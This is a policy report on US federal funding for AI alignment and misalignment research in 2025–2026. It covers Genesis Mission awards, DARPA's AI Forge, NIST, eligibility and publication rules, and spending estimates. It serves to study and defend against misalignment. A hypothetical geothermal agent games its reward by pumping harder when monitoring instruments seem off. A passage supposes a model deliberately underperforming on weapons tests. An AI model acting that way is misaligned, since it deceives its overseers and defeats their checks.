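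Outside researchers could apply through the open call. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) offers two sizes of award. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and the department decides after six months whether the team may continue. A Phase II team gets $6 million to $15 million over three years. Most teams had to include partners of at least two kinds, such as a national laboratory and a university.

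The call is less restrictive than AI Forge in some ways. The lead researcher does not have to be an American citizen or permanent resident, and a university can lead one application in each of the roughly 99 research areas, rather than only one overall. But nine months is a short time to study a new question about AI, and the department expects to give Phase II money to only a small fraction of the Phase I teams.

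In July, the Genesis Mission selected 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding* reports more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6% succeeded. Prometheus, an Idaho National Laboratory project to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor, received by far the largest award, $60 million over three years.

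The department gave no total for July, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* notes. Agarwal's *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science* reports that every winner except one received a Phase I award, which makes an estimate possible. At $500,000 to $750,000 each, the 277 small projects would cost about $140 million to $210 million, and Prometheus would bring the total to between $200 million and $270 million.

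In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 Phase II projects and six more Phase I projects. It gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two announcements. The projects would together cost roughly $360 million to $430 million, well above the $294 million in the call. The department may have found more money, or it may plan to pay for the later years of the large projects from future budgets. It warned in July that selecting a project does not commit it to providing funding, so these sums should not be read as obligations.

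The department planned another competition for FY2027 with new research areas, which could include misalignment, but Congress will have to supply more money for it. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) also reports $96 million for early-career researchers, announced on the same day as the October projects.

### What the $5 billion covers

The largest figure attached to the Genesis Mission is the more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" that the White House announced in July 2026 (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The commitments come from more than 15 agencies, including NSF, NASA, NIST and the National Institutes of Health, and cover research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The announcement does not break the total down by agency or specify how many years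 it covers. Spent in one year, $5 billion would be more than half of NSF's budget, but over ten years it would average $500 million a year.

Most of the $5 billion is probably not new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the House Science Committee it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Congress had not passed a full-year budget for FY2027, so the agencies could commit only money they already had or hoped to get. Some of the work had also begun before the pledge. NIST's contribution appears to include the two MITRE centers it had announced seven months earlier.

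If agencies are moving existing money into Genesis, other research could lose funding. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. A professor with a pending NSF proposal on interpretability can't easily turn it into a Genesis proposal, because none of the 18 challenges the White House names is about the reliability of AI. The challenges include childhood cancer, the power grid, quantum computers and the certification of nuclear weapon parts.

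The partners' $800 million is separate from the federal money. The Department of Energy (2026) attributes it to members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, a partnership with companies, universities and other groups. Members may contribute computing power, technical help or access to their AI models instead of cash.

### How much goes to checking the AI

The call has roughly 99 research areas, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, and at least five are mainly about making AI dependable or secure. One is for AI coding tools that guarantee correct numbers, record where their results came from and offer "interpretable performance diagnostics", which explain why a program runs slowly, not why a model chose its answer. Another is for models that do mathematics more reliably.

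The other three areas deal with attacks on scientific AI. The Department of Energy wants tools that search models for weaknesses, detect tampered data, and notice attacks as they happen. It warns that an attacker might quietly corrupt a model so that it supports false scientific conclusions, and that the "black box" nature of advanced models could make this hard to detect. Interpretability research would help here, but the threat described in the call is an outside attacker. None of the five areas covers the possibility that a model might learn the wrong goal by itself.

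Announcements from universities and laboratories identify at least seven awards that fit this description:

| Project | Where it is based or listed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time trust layer for AI that helps run research facilities | University of Texas at Arlington | Broad, possibly adjacent |
| Robustness of scientific AI to attack | University of Arizona | Broad |
| Robustness of power-grid AI to attack | University of Arkansas | Broad |
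| Two projects on secure and trustworthy supercomputing | UNC Charlotte | Broad |
| Verifiable AI agents for cooling data centers | Pacific Northwest's list | Broad |
| Protection from cyberattacks for AI that runs small reactors | Pacific Northwest's list | Broad |

The Texas project is the closest to alignment. The department is giving it $750,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest*. The team is working with EPICS, software that operates particle accelerators, telescopes and other large instruments. A layer that stops an AI system from sending harmful commands could help whether they result from a hacker or from the system's own mistaken goal. If the team tests both cases, the project is adjacent to alignment research. Lopez (2026), in *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative*, describes the project more broadly as a way to ensure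 that scientists can trust AI.

The descriptions of the other projects are short. Berkeley Lab lists the Arizona project, PARSE, under cybersecurity, but the university's announcement, *Department of Energy selects 5 U of A research projects* (Rosenberg, 2026), uses the phrase "trustworthy AI". The Arkansas project appears in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026). UNC Charlotte (2026) quotes a dean who used the words "secure and trustworthy".

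Seven projects are about 2% of the 297. At Phase I rates they would cost $3.5 million to $5.25 million, or about 1% of the estimated total. These figures are minimums, because many projects have no detailed public announcement. If the department had spread its awards evenly over the 99 areas, the five areas would have received 15 projects worth $7.5 million to $11 million, or 2% to 3% of the money. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, though core research could well have received no money.

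Counting projects by keyword would give a much larger and less useful total. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) takes part in 48 Genesis projects, and three of their titles mention uncertainty, but those three use AI to reduce uncertainty about clouds or the power grid. Similarly, the typical project at UW–Madison (2026) applies AI to physics, copper mining or fusion. Scientists on such projects have to check their models, but that is not the subject of their research.

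The estimate also leaves out some large projects in which checking is one task among many. Counting the whole of one average Phase II award, about $13 million, would more than triple the total. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, is funding the security challenges separately, so the estimate excludes those too. NNSA has more reason than a chemist to demand proof that an AI system is dependable, but its projects are less likely to be public.

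### Checking a model of the ground and checking an agent's goals

MAESTRO, one of the large projects, shows how ordinary scientific checking can lead to an alignment problem. This geology project, led by the University of California, Irvine, uses AI agents to manage geothermal wells. Engineers pump water through cracks in hot rock and use the heat to make electricity. Pumping too hard can cause small earthquakes.

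Suppose first that the AI predicts only the temperature of the water coming out, and gives each prediction a range that should contain the true temperature 90% of the time. Scientists wait for 100 measurements. If about 90 fall within the ranges, the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If only 70 do, the model is overconfident. Scientists should then repeat the test at a new site, because the model may fail in different rock. This can be difficult and expensive, but the rock behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

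Suppose the AI also controls the pumps, and its developers reward it for producing heat and penalize it whenever the instruments detect an earthquake above a certain size. The instruments sometimes shut down for maintenance, so the AI could learn to pump gently while they are on and hard while they are off. It would get an excellent score, and all its temperature predictions could still be correct. A better model of the ground would make it better at avoiding the penalty this way.

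To catch the agent, the engineers could tell it that the instruments are off while secretly running a second set. They should pick the hours at random, since real maintenance might coincide with high demand for electricity. If the agent pumps 15% harder in 40 hours of pretended maintenance than in 40 other randomly chosen hours, they have good evidence that it has learned to avoid the penalty rather than the earthquakes. But an agent that recognizes the trick might behave well in those hours too, and the engineers would then have to look for evidence in its internal workings.

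Both kinds of checking benefit from fresh test data, complete logs and people who try hard to make the system fail. According to PNNL, MAESTRO's designers will also train it with rewards based on the conservation of energy and related physical laws. They want to prevent "reward hacking", which is when an AI system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. These rewards should catch an agent that reports more heat than the rock could have supplied, but not the agent that pumps too hard during maintenance, because that agent really does produce the heat.

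MAESTRO as a whole falls outside the three classes, but its team has a real system, a measurable reward and a reason to worry about reward hacking. With a small additional grant, an alignment researcher could use the system to run a core experiment.

### What individual laboratories study

The laboratories' part in Genesis says more about their size than about their interest in dependable AI:

| Laboratory | Genesis projects led | Projects joined |
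|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 10 | 19 |
| Oak Ridge | 9 | 32 |
| Brookhaven | 7 | 30 |
| Sandia | 6 | 17 |

These counts come from DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI focused Genesis Mission* (2026), Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*, Brookhaven National Laboratory, and Sandia Lab News (2026). The laboratories' more relevant AI work is mostly older and has other funding.

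Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023. Like SABER, the center does broad research, looking for ways that attackers could exploit AI in areas such as computer security, face recognition, satellite imagery and the detection of nuclear weapons programs. It has worked with the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security.

In 2024, Livermore researchers trained image classifiers of many sizes to resist manipulated pictures, then used the results to predict how much more computing power would help. Their best model was right 74% of the time on a standard set of attacks. They predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90% however large the models became. People shown the manipulated pictures also scored about 90%, partly because some pictures had changed so much that the original label was no longer correct. Because of this flaw in the benchmark, a perfect score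 would be a poor goal for further spending.

That year Livermore scientists also worked with several universities to test whether shrinking a language model makes it less trustworthy. Storing the model's numbers less precisely did little harm, but deleting half of them did a lot. The tests covered fairness, privacy and ethics as well as resistance to attack, so the study is arguably adjacent to alignment research.

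Pacific Northwest has done more direct work on interpretability. In 2023 its researchers compared the internal activity of different language models and found that this could reveal differences in how the models would handle unfamiliar material, even when they scored the same on ordinary tests. Alignment researchers would want a similar way to distinguish between two models that behave equally well under supervision. The study is only adjacent to alignment research, but it shows that a laboratory can do this kind of work without a special program.

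Sandia's strength is measuring uncertainty. It helped test the detectors in TrojAI, and it maintains Dakota, free software that runs a simulation many times with slightly different inputs to measure how much the output changes. Engineers can do the same with an AI model that imitates a simulation. The method is less informative for an agent that makes long plans, because engineers may not think to vary the inputs that matter most.

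Argonne led development of a method for evaluating AI research assistants, published in 2025. The method starts with multiple-choice and open questions, then has scientists work through a realistic problem with the model, and finally studies how large numbers of researchers use it in their own work. The last two steps could reveal bad behavior that exam questions would not, such as inventing a result when an experiment fails. Argonne also leads AI4HPC, a Phase II Genesis project on using AI to rewrite old scientific programs. The project team will record which AI interaction led to each change and check the science "beyond pass/fail tests", as PNNL describes it. That should make it harder for an agent to pass by cheating, as some agents did in the federal testing center's evaluations.

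Los Alamos leads seven Genesis projects. One is an autonomous AI system for qualifying nuclear fuel, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Qualifying a fuel means gathering enough evidence that it is safe to use. If the AI chooses the experiments and is rewarded for finishing quickly, it might learn to choose experiments the fuel is likely to pass, so someone will need to check its choices as well as its data. In 2025, Los Alamos researchers also published a way to detect attacks by looking for changes in how a model matches pictures with text.

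Spending on this work is hard to estimate because the department pays laboratories' Genesis awards under their existing management contracts instead of issuing separate grants. A contract that covers thousands of employees may therefore be the only public record of a three-person interpretability project.

### Nuclear and biological testing with AI companies

The laboratories have worked most closely with AI companies on weapons risks. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in 2024 to test whether its Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 the two announced a classifier that distinguishes harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. NNSA experts supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to generate artificial test conversations. The classifier caught about 95% of the harmful ones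 and raised no false alarms. Harmful conversations with real users may be less obvious than artificial ones, so the classifier could perform worse in practice.

The list of warning signs and the artificial conversations let the government and Anthropic build the classifier without exchanging the government's classified weapons designs or Anthropic users' private conversations, which they could not share with each other.

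In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether GPT-4o, which could process images and speech, helped people carry out real laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and inserting genetic material into them. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a biological weapon. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether a model could answer written questions about biology. The study would include both experts and beginners, because a model that was useless to an expert could still help a beginner a great deal.

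All of this is broad research, since it concerns what people might do with a model. But it relies on an assumption about alignment, that the model is answering as well as it can during the test. A model that recognized a weapons test could deliberately give poor answers and appear safer than it is. The laboratories' experts can tell whether an answer about plutonium is wrong, but they can't tell from the answer alone whether the model knew the right one. To trust their tests, they would need research on hidden knowledge and deception, which Genesis does not ask for.

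## How the security framing shapes what is studied and published

Testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon is clearly security work. Since 2025, the government has mostly used the same label for research on detecting concealed knowledge in models, which could be described in several ways. If only the label has changed, a professor could resubmit a 2023 alignment proposal after rewriting the first page. But some good proposals no longer have an obvious source of funding if the government has also changed the kinds of research it funds.

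NSF's 2023 call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and DARPA's 2026 agenda for AI Forge are the closest federal documents to compare, but they differ in lead agency as well as language. DARPA works for the military and would probably have written about operators and attackers in any year. NIST's descriptions of its AI consortium, in which outside organizations help the agency develop ways to measure AI, avoid this problem because the same agency wrote them in 2023 and 2026.

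### Which questions agencies choose

A professor might propose to study a drone that flies competently to a red tent with no supply depot beside it. NSF would have called this behavior "competently achieving unintended objectives" in 2023, and DARPA would call it "internal misalignment" in 2026. The proposal would fit at least as well in 2026 as in 2023.

Her colleague wants to protect the same drone from saboteurs who tamper with its training data. In 2023 he would have had to look for funding elsewhere, because NSF's call excluded research on attackers. DARPA made his subject one of its 15 challenges.

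A third researcher studies software that helps judges set bail. The software reports high confidence even about defendants unlike any in its data. NSF counted unjustified confidence among the "silent failures" it wanted to prevent, and listed criminal justice and health care among the fields it had in mind. DARPA's agenda mentions neither field. The researcher could propose applying the same mathematics to a drone, but that study would reveal little about bail decisions.

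The consortium's wording changed more plainly. In its 2023 founding notice for the group, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST promised measurements to promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, has nearly the same sentence but ends with "the development and use of AI".

Officials also stopped talking about the people AI affects. In 2023 NIST's director said that "impacted communities" would take part in the consortium, according to ASME's *NIST Launches AI Safety Consortium*, and a colleague hoped AI would benefit everyone "in a safe and equitable way", as Metrology News reported. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted and asked members to help reduce "ideological bias". When NIST renamed the consortium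 in May 2026, its deputy director invited "technically capable organizations".

Some research on bias continues in one of the consortium's six task groups, which works with IARPA on bias, misinformation and leaks of sensitive information. The group's goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its work might cover a model that gives an analyst a slanted summary of a foreign election, but probably not one that rejects qualified loan applicants. Another group is developing tools to assess AI's risks and impacts, which could leave some room for research on harm to society.

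The security framing explains only part of the decline in fairness research. NSF's 2023 call did not list fairness among its notions of safety, and the agency's separate fairness program with Amazon held its last competition in 2021. In 2025, NSF canceled grants that conflicted with the administration's position on diversity, a policy separate from its interest in security.

| Subject | Before 2025 | Since 2025 | Change |
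|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that pursue the wrong goal | "Unintended objectives" | "Internal misalignment" and "goal misgeneralization" | New name |
| Inspection of a model's internals | One possible method | Part of one of three main research areas | More prominent |
| Attacks on AI systems | Outside the 2023 safety call | One of three main research areas | Added |
| Agents that handle both secret and public data | Not mentioned | Part of the sandboxing challenge | Added |
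| Bias | A question of fairness to the public | A task group for intelligence analysis | Narrowed |
| Medicine and criminal justice | Named as settings for safety research | Not in the AI Forge agenda | Dropped |
| Affected communities | Expected to take part in the consortium | Not in the 2026 announcement | Dropped |

For misalignment itself, mostly the vocabulary has changed. The displaced topics concern harm to the public, and the main new topic concerns attackers.

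### The grant provision in the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which also set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, is the clearest case of security language directing grant money. In it, Trump gave the White House budget office 30 days, until July 2, 2026, to determine whether any federal grant programs had "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

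The phrase could mean AI that finds flaws in ordinary software or methods that find flaws in AI. The first meaning is more likely, because the preceding paragraph of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A tool that finds a bug in a hospital's billing system falls outside all three classes of alignment research, while one that finds ways to trick a chatbot would count as broad research. An applicant could stretch "vulnerability" to cover a model's tendency to cheat on tests, but relying on that reading would be risky.

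The provision comes with no new money. If a program had $20 million for computer security and steered $5 million toward vulnerability detection, all other applicants, including interpretability teams, would compete for the remaining $15 million. Those teams would be worse off even though nobody had decided to cut interpretability. Trump did not ask the budget office to publish its answer. The order has no similar provision for interpretability or misalignment.

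### Who may apply

In its 2023 call, NSF set eligibility by institution. Accredited American universities and US nonprofit research organizations could apply, with no citizenship requirement for the lead researcher. A university could submit any number of proposals.

AI Forge is stricter on both counts, and it requires co-leads as well as the lead researcher to be citizens or permanent residents. According to GovSignals, someone on an H-1B, the usual work visa for skilled foreigners, can serve as a technical lead but not as a co-lead. This mainly affects young faculty. For example, an assistant professor who arrived from Toronto last year could have led an NSF project on deceptive models, but at AI Forge an eligible colleague would have to lead it.

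Every participant who is not a citizen, including permanent residents, has to file a written justification, a separate DARPA form and two identity documents. This is a modest burden for one person, but more than half of new US doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas, so a typical lab would have to do it several times. The rules haven't kept universities from joining, but university participation doesn't show which researchers chose not to take part because of the paperwork.

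SABER, the program that attacks military AI systems, is much stricter. DARPA wants the lead researcher to be a citizen with a security clearance, and the main contractor must be able to store secret documents before it wins the award. A university can join as a subcontractor, and its foreign students can take part if they are permanent residents, but the university needs a plan to keep them away from anything classified.

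The best-documented recent effect on foreign researchers comes from an unpublished NIST policy. In early 2026 supervisors told noncitizens that they could work at the agency for no more than three years, counting time already served, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). A doctorate often takes longer, at five years or more. Reviews would start in March with people from countries such as China, Iran and Russia, and reach Canadians and Britons by the end of the year. The University of Maryland and the University of Colorado Boulder had 33 international students doing research at NIST, and Maryland had another 31 postdocs and senior scientists who could lose their places.

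According to the Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), NIST then retreated in writing when its acting director told staff on March 6 that there was no "explicit ban" and no mandatory time limit. But the agency had already shortened some researchers' agreements and did not restore the original dates, and people inside NIST said that some foreign colleagues were leaving anyway. At a Senate hearing on March 5, Arvind Raman, now NIST's director and the acting head of its AI testing center, would not promise that current doctoral students could finish their work there.

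Most of the researchers in these accounts work in physics and quantum science, and neither account mentions an AI project that lost a researcher. The episode still matters to alignment researchers deciding whether to work with the agency, because it shows that a verbal instruction can end a research visit early. NIST's consortium, by contrast, has become more open to foreign organizations and encourages them to apply, subject to screening.

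### What researchers may publish

A university's freedom to publish depends largely on whether the government considers a project fundamental research. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of such research should stay open unless the government classifies them. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States legally counts as an export and may require a license, but export rules generally exempt the results of fundamental research. A professor who lets a sponsor approve her papers usually loses that exemption and may then need a license to share the work with foreign citizens in her lab.

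Researchers can go to prison for violating export controls. In 2009 a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years, partly for giving graduate students from China and Iran access to data from an Air Force drone project. Many universities avoid this risk by refusing contracts that restrict publication.

DARPA describes AI Forge projects as fundamental research, which fits its preference for open-source licenses. A team that finds a better way to detect deception should therefore be able to publish it, and a foreign student whom DARPA has approved can normally help without an export license. However, DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research, possibly because it expects some projects to continue in a more restricted form.

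DARPA must review and approve every paper from the SABER program before submission. This requirement has probably done little harm to alignment research so far, since the program does not cover language models. It would do more harm in a program on models that deceive their operators. Other researchers would need to see which detection methods failed as well as which succeeded, and a sponsor might reasonably worry about telling adversaries which methods fail.

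NIST has an unusual rule that limits what members of its consortium say about it in public. It gives them a three-sentence statement and tells them to say nothing more. They can share NIST's announcements on social media, and they should send the agency drafts of opinion articles for clearance. The rule covers publicity, not research papers, but a member who thought the consortium was neglecting misalignment would have trouble saying so publicly.

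The halt in the testing center's reports has probably kept more information from alignment researchers than any of these contract terms, because a university can refuse a contract but not a decision made inside the government.

### How agencies judge success

In 2023 NSF planned to judge its program a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to use in unpredictable settings and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance, such as work that only made a drone's vision more accurate.

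DARPA's agenda has no such exclusion. Two of its control challenges instead call for sandboxes that contain an agent, and tools that correct one, "without degrading mission" effectiveness or performance. NSF might have funded a sandbox that stopped an agent from leaking files but added ten seconds to every action, as a first step. A military reviewer could reasonably reject it because soldiers would turn it off. DARPA does accept that there will be trade-offs, and suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions.

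NSF and DARPA also describe their research as serving different people. NSF announced its 2023 awards as a way to make AI progress "go hand in hand with user safety". DARPA wants AI that is "understandable to its operators" and hopes the research will help companies and agencies adopt AI faster. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and all but NSF and the testing center are in defense or intelligence.

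A test of control often serves the public as well as the operator, since both want an agent that does what it is told. But if a phone company tells its chatbot to talk customers out of canceling, and the chatbot does so by exhausting them, it would pass the test because it followed its operator's intent, even though the customers were worse off.

### Whether security language helps alignment research

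*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) was an early argument for security language. Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at a Berlin think tank, wrote that governments should greatly increase funding for alignment research and present it as protection against national security threats. He reasoned that the funding would not depend on which party was in office, because people of every party want to prevent engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and loss of control over AI. It also would not depend on public pressure, which he considered weak. He cited a survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe AI development to a race, but he thought few of them cared enough to put the issue on the political agenda.

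Later events give him some support. He published the article 11 weeks before the AI Safety Institute was renamed, and wording about misalignment has survived in a defense program under an administration that dislikes the word "safety". The president has also treated DARPA and the testing center better than NSF in his budget requests. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Nonnecke also accepts the security argument. She calls the opacity of AI models "a serious national security risk" and says many of the Action Plan's provisions fall within a bipartisan consensus.

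The security framing offers only limited protection. The White House's July 2026 research priorities no longer included interpretability, only a year after the Action Plan had justified it on security grounds. Nonnecke warns that officials could use vague language about ideology to suppress legitimate ethical safeguards, and a security label would not necessarily stop them.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, take nearly the opposite view from Fox. They argued in 2025 that AI companies and some safety organizations had used talk of an arms race to replace established safety methods with looser ones. In their view, this speeds up military use of AI and lets technologists, rather than the democratic process, decide how much risk to human life is acceptable. The sponsor list, the condition about mission performance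 and the June order all fit their concern. The order singles out vulnerability detection for grants and does not mention systems that fail without an attacker.

DARPA has answered the complaint that it favors research on attacks. It notes in *SABER* that much earlier work dealt with natural failures, such as a system meeting conditions missing from its training. On this account, attacks were the neglected problem. That is a fair defense of SABER, but plenty of research on failures such as a camera not working in fog does not mean there has been enough on the very different problem of agents that behave well only when someone is watching.

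Fox's side can also point out that core research did not do much better under the older language. NSF's 2023 program had "safe" in its name, but only one of its first awards was for core research. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that the other awards at least covered things the public uses every day, such as roads and electric power.

Fox has the stronger argument about which questions misalignment researchers can ask. The critics are more persuasive about everything else, including who may lead a project and who can see the results. Their objection about the public mostly concerns research outside alignment, since a system can do exactly what its operator wants and still hurt people. Security-funded research is a poor substitute for that work, so an agency that wants it done will have to fund it separately.

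Fox defines the research more broadly than the government does. He wanted work that increases "societal control over powerful AI", whereas DARPA asks for control by the operator. He also warned that military partnerships with AI companies would give those companies more political leverage. AI Forge is such a partnership, so it carries this risk even though it is also the program that best supports his case for security funding.

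## Estimating how much reaches misalignment research

No official figure for federal spending on misalignment research appears to exist. The government's annual reports on AI research spending have no category for it, and Congress does not fund it separately. Adding up the programs gives a rough central estimate of $2 million for core research in FY2025 and $3 million in FY2026. A third of the FY2026 figure depends on unannounced AI Forge awards. Adjacent research, such as interpretability and evaluation, adds about $9 million in FY2025 and $13 million in FY2026. Publicly named grants account for only about $300,000 a year of the core estimate, and the rest is based on assumptions that others could reasonably change.

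### What the official totals count

The closest thing to an official count is NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress that the White House published in May 2026. NITRD sorts federal computing research into 12 program areas, including AI, and describes six kinds of AI work. The nearest to alignment is "security and resilience of AI systems". It includes protection against hackers and data leaks, as well as the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI, which NITRD describes in the same words as the White House's FY2027 priorities memo.

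NITRD gives no dollar amount for any of the six. A particular grant would also be hard to locate. If NSF funded a study of whether a delivery robot hides its mistakes, it could report the money under AI security, AI evaluation, robotics, or networked physical systems, the area that includes "assured autonomy".

NITRD gives totals for AI as a whole. One column covers programs mainly about AI, and a separate table covers the AI portion of programs in the other 11 areas.

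| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs mainly about AI | $2,237 million | $2,357 million | $1,834 million |
| AI portion of other programs | $1,674 million | $1,834 million | $989 million |
| Total | $3,911 million | $4,191 million | $2,823 million |

The FY2025 total of $4.19 billion is the best available figure for all federal AI research, though it reflects the budgets Congress enacted, not the grants and contracts agencies signed. The FY2026 column is much less useful because it shows the president's request, large parts of which Congress had rejected four months before NITRD published the column. There seems to be no enacted total for FY2026.

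Older official figures are not directly comparable. An earlier NITRD page covers only nondefense research, for which the president requested $3.3 billion in FY2025. On that page, "Core AI" means programs mainly about AI, not core research on misalignment.

The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, accounts for the largest share of the $4.19 billion, about $1.26 billion or 30%. NSF accounts for $890 million. Its website says "over $700 million", probably because NSF counts fewer of the programs that only partly involve AI.

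### Earlier estimates

*A better “Statement on AI Risk?”*, a draft statement for experts to sign, was posted on LessWrong in November 2024. It claims that the US spends less than $0.1 billion a year on "AI alignment/safety", compared with $800 billion a year on the military. It gives no source or definition for the alignment figure. The comparison suggests that the author meant government spending, but the author has also used $0.1 billion for AI safety spending in general.

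The claim is almost certainly true as a ceiling on core and adjacent federal research, but it is too loose to be an estimate, since it would hold whether the total was $3 million or $99 million. It may be false if "safety" includes broad research on reliability and security, because the central estimate for all three classes in FY2026 is about $109 million.

Two wikis give more specific numbers but support them less well. The AI-written Longterm Wiki puts current government funding at $100 million a year, including $20 million from NSF. NIST's whole AI budget is $56 million, too little to cover the other $80 million. The EA Crux Project gives $10 million to $50 million for "AISI/NSF", with no year or calculation, and "AISI" could mean either the American or the British institute. Neither estimate is reliable, although the second includes the central FY2026 figure for core and adjacent research,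 $16 million. An unexplained range that wide could easily include it by chance.

In about 2023, the Federation of American Scientists made a better-defined estimate that NSF's programs focused on trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI research. Its examples were Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) and a program on fairness in AI. Most of that work belonged at best to the broad class, and both programs have since stopped holding competitions. The figure is therefore a poor guide to current funding for misalignment research, though it is still useful for gauging the size of the broad class.

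A reader commenting on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated NSF's AI safety funding for 2024 at $5 million. The reader didn't explain the number and warned that the table containing it "does not consider uncertainty". The estimate is close to the $6 million calculated below for NSF's core and adjacent research, but it is still a guess.

### From an award to a yearly figure

Most awards last several years, some have private partners, and many are only partly about misalignment. A simple formula adjusts for all of this:

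Annual spending = total award × federal share × fraction on topic ÷ length in years

NSF awarded the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 for research on what human preferences mean for AI alignment. If the grant lasts four years, NSF funds all of it and the whole project counts as misalignment research, that comes to about $150,000 a year. Over three years, it would be about $200,000 a year. Both are plausible because typical projects in one of NSF's main computing programs receive $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

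The federal share matters more for SLES, because Open Philanthropy paid for about a quarter of the program. The 11 awards in the first round averaged $991,000. If the Harvard project on generative AI received that average over four years, and NSF paid three-quarters of it, the federal government was spending about $186,000 a year on the project.

In a hypothetical AI Forge award, a university receives $1.5 million, the first competition's maximum, to build a sandbox for AI agents. Half the work deals with agents that have learned the wrong goals, and half with aligned agents that leak secret files by accident. The government pays the full amount, since any computing credits from companies are extra. Everything here except the cap and the 12-month term is assumed. This gives $1.5 million × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or $750,000 of core research. DARPA's broader award range goes up to $3 million "or higher",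 so the same project could count for twice as much.

That one-year project might span two fiscal years. If the team starts on January 1, 2027, it will do nine months of work in FY2027, three in FY2028, and none in FY2026, the year of the competition. The formula also overstates awards shorter than a year. A nine-month Genesis award of $750,000 would count as $1 million a year, more than the team will receive in total. The totals below therefore count any award of a year or less once, at its full value, in the fiscal year of its competition.

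### Assumptions for each agency

NSF's low estimates include only the awards and programs already identified. The estimate for core research covers the Amherst and Harvard projects, which together total about $336,000 a year. The estimate for adjacent research includes the grants to Cornell, Northwestern, George Mason and Tulane, and the SLES project at UCLA, which total about $725,000 a year. The Northeastern facility that gives researchers access to model internals adds $1.8 million a year if its $9 million is spread over five years.

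Web searches surely missed some grants. The central estimate assumes they found one dollar in four, so it multiplies the individual grants by four, though no outside figure supports that multiplier. The high estimate multiplies them by 12, which brings NSF's adjacent research to $10.5 million. The Federation of American Scientists found that interpretability received roughly 2% of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate, and applying that share to the $549 million NSF spent on programs mainly about AI in FY2025 would give a similar total of $11 million.

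Estimates of NSF's funding for broad research in FY2025 range from $8 million, which covers SLES and a few other known awards, to $33 million, which is based on the Federation's 6% share for robustness and safety. The central estimate uses its $20 million figure for trustworthy AI. The FY2026 estimates add about $3 million for the new Brown institute on AI assistants.

The estimate assumes that the AI center had a budget of $10 million in FY2025, when Congress set no separate sum, and uses NIST's $11 million for FY2026. Of the seven main pieces of work the center has made public since June 2025, one was adjacent and none was core. The central estimate therefore treats 80% of the budget as broad, 15% as adjacent, and 5% as core to allow for unpublished work on misalignment. The core share could be anywhere from zero to 20%. For the rest of NIST's AI program, the estimate assumes that 5% of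 the money is adjacent and 30% is broad.

The central case assumes five AI Forge awards of $1.5 million each, for a total of $7.5 million. It splits that total by the share of the 15 challenges DARPA published in June that fall into each category, which gives $1 million for core research, $3.5 million for adjacent and $3 million for broad. The high case assumes ten awards and counts five of the challenges as core instead of two.

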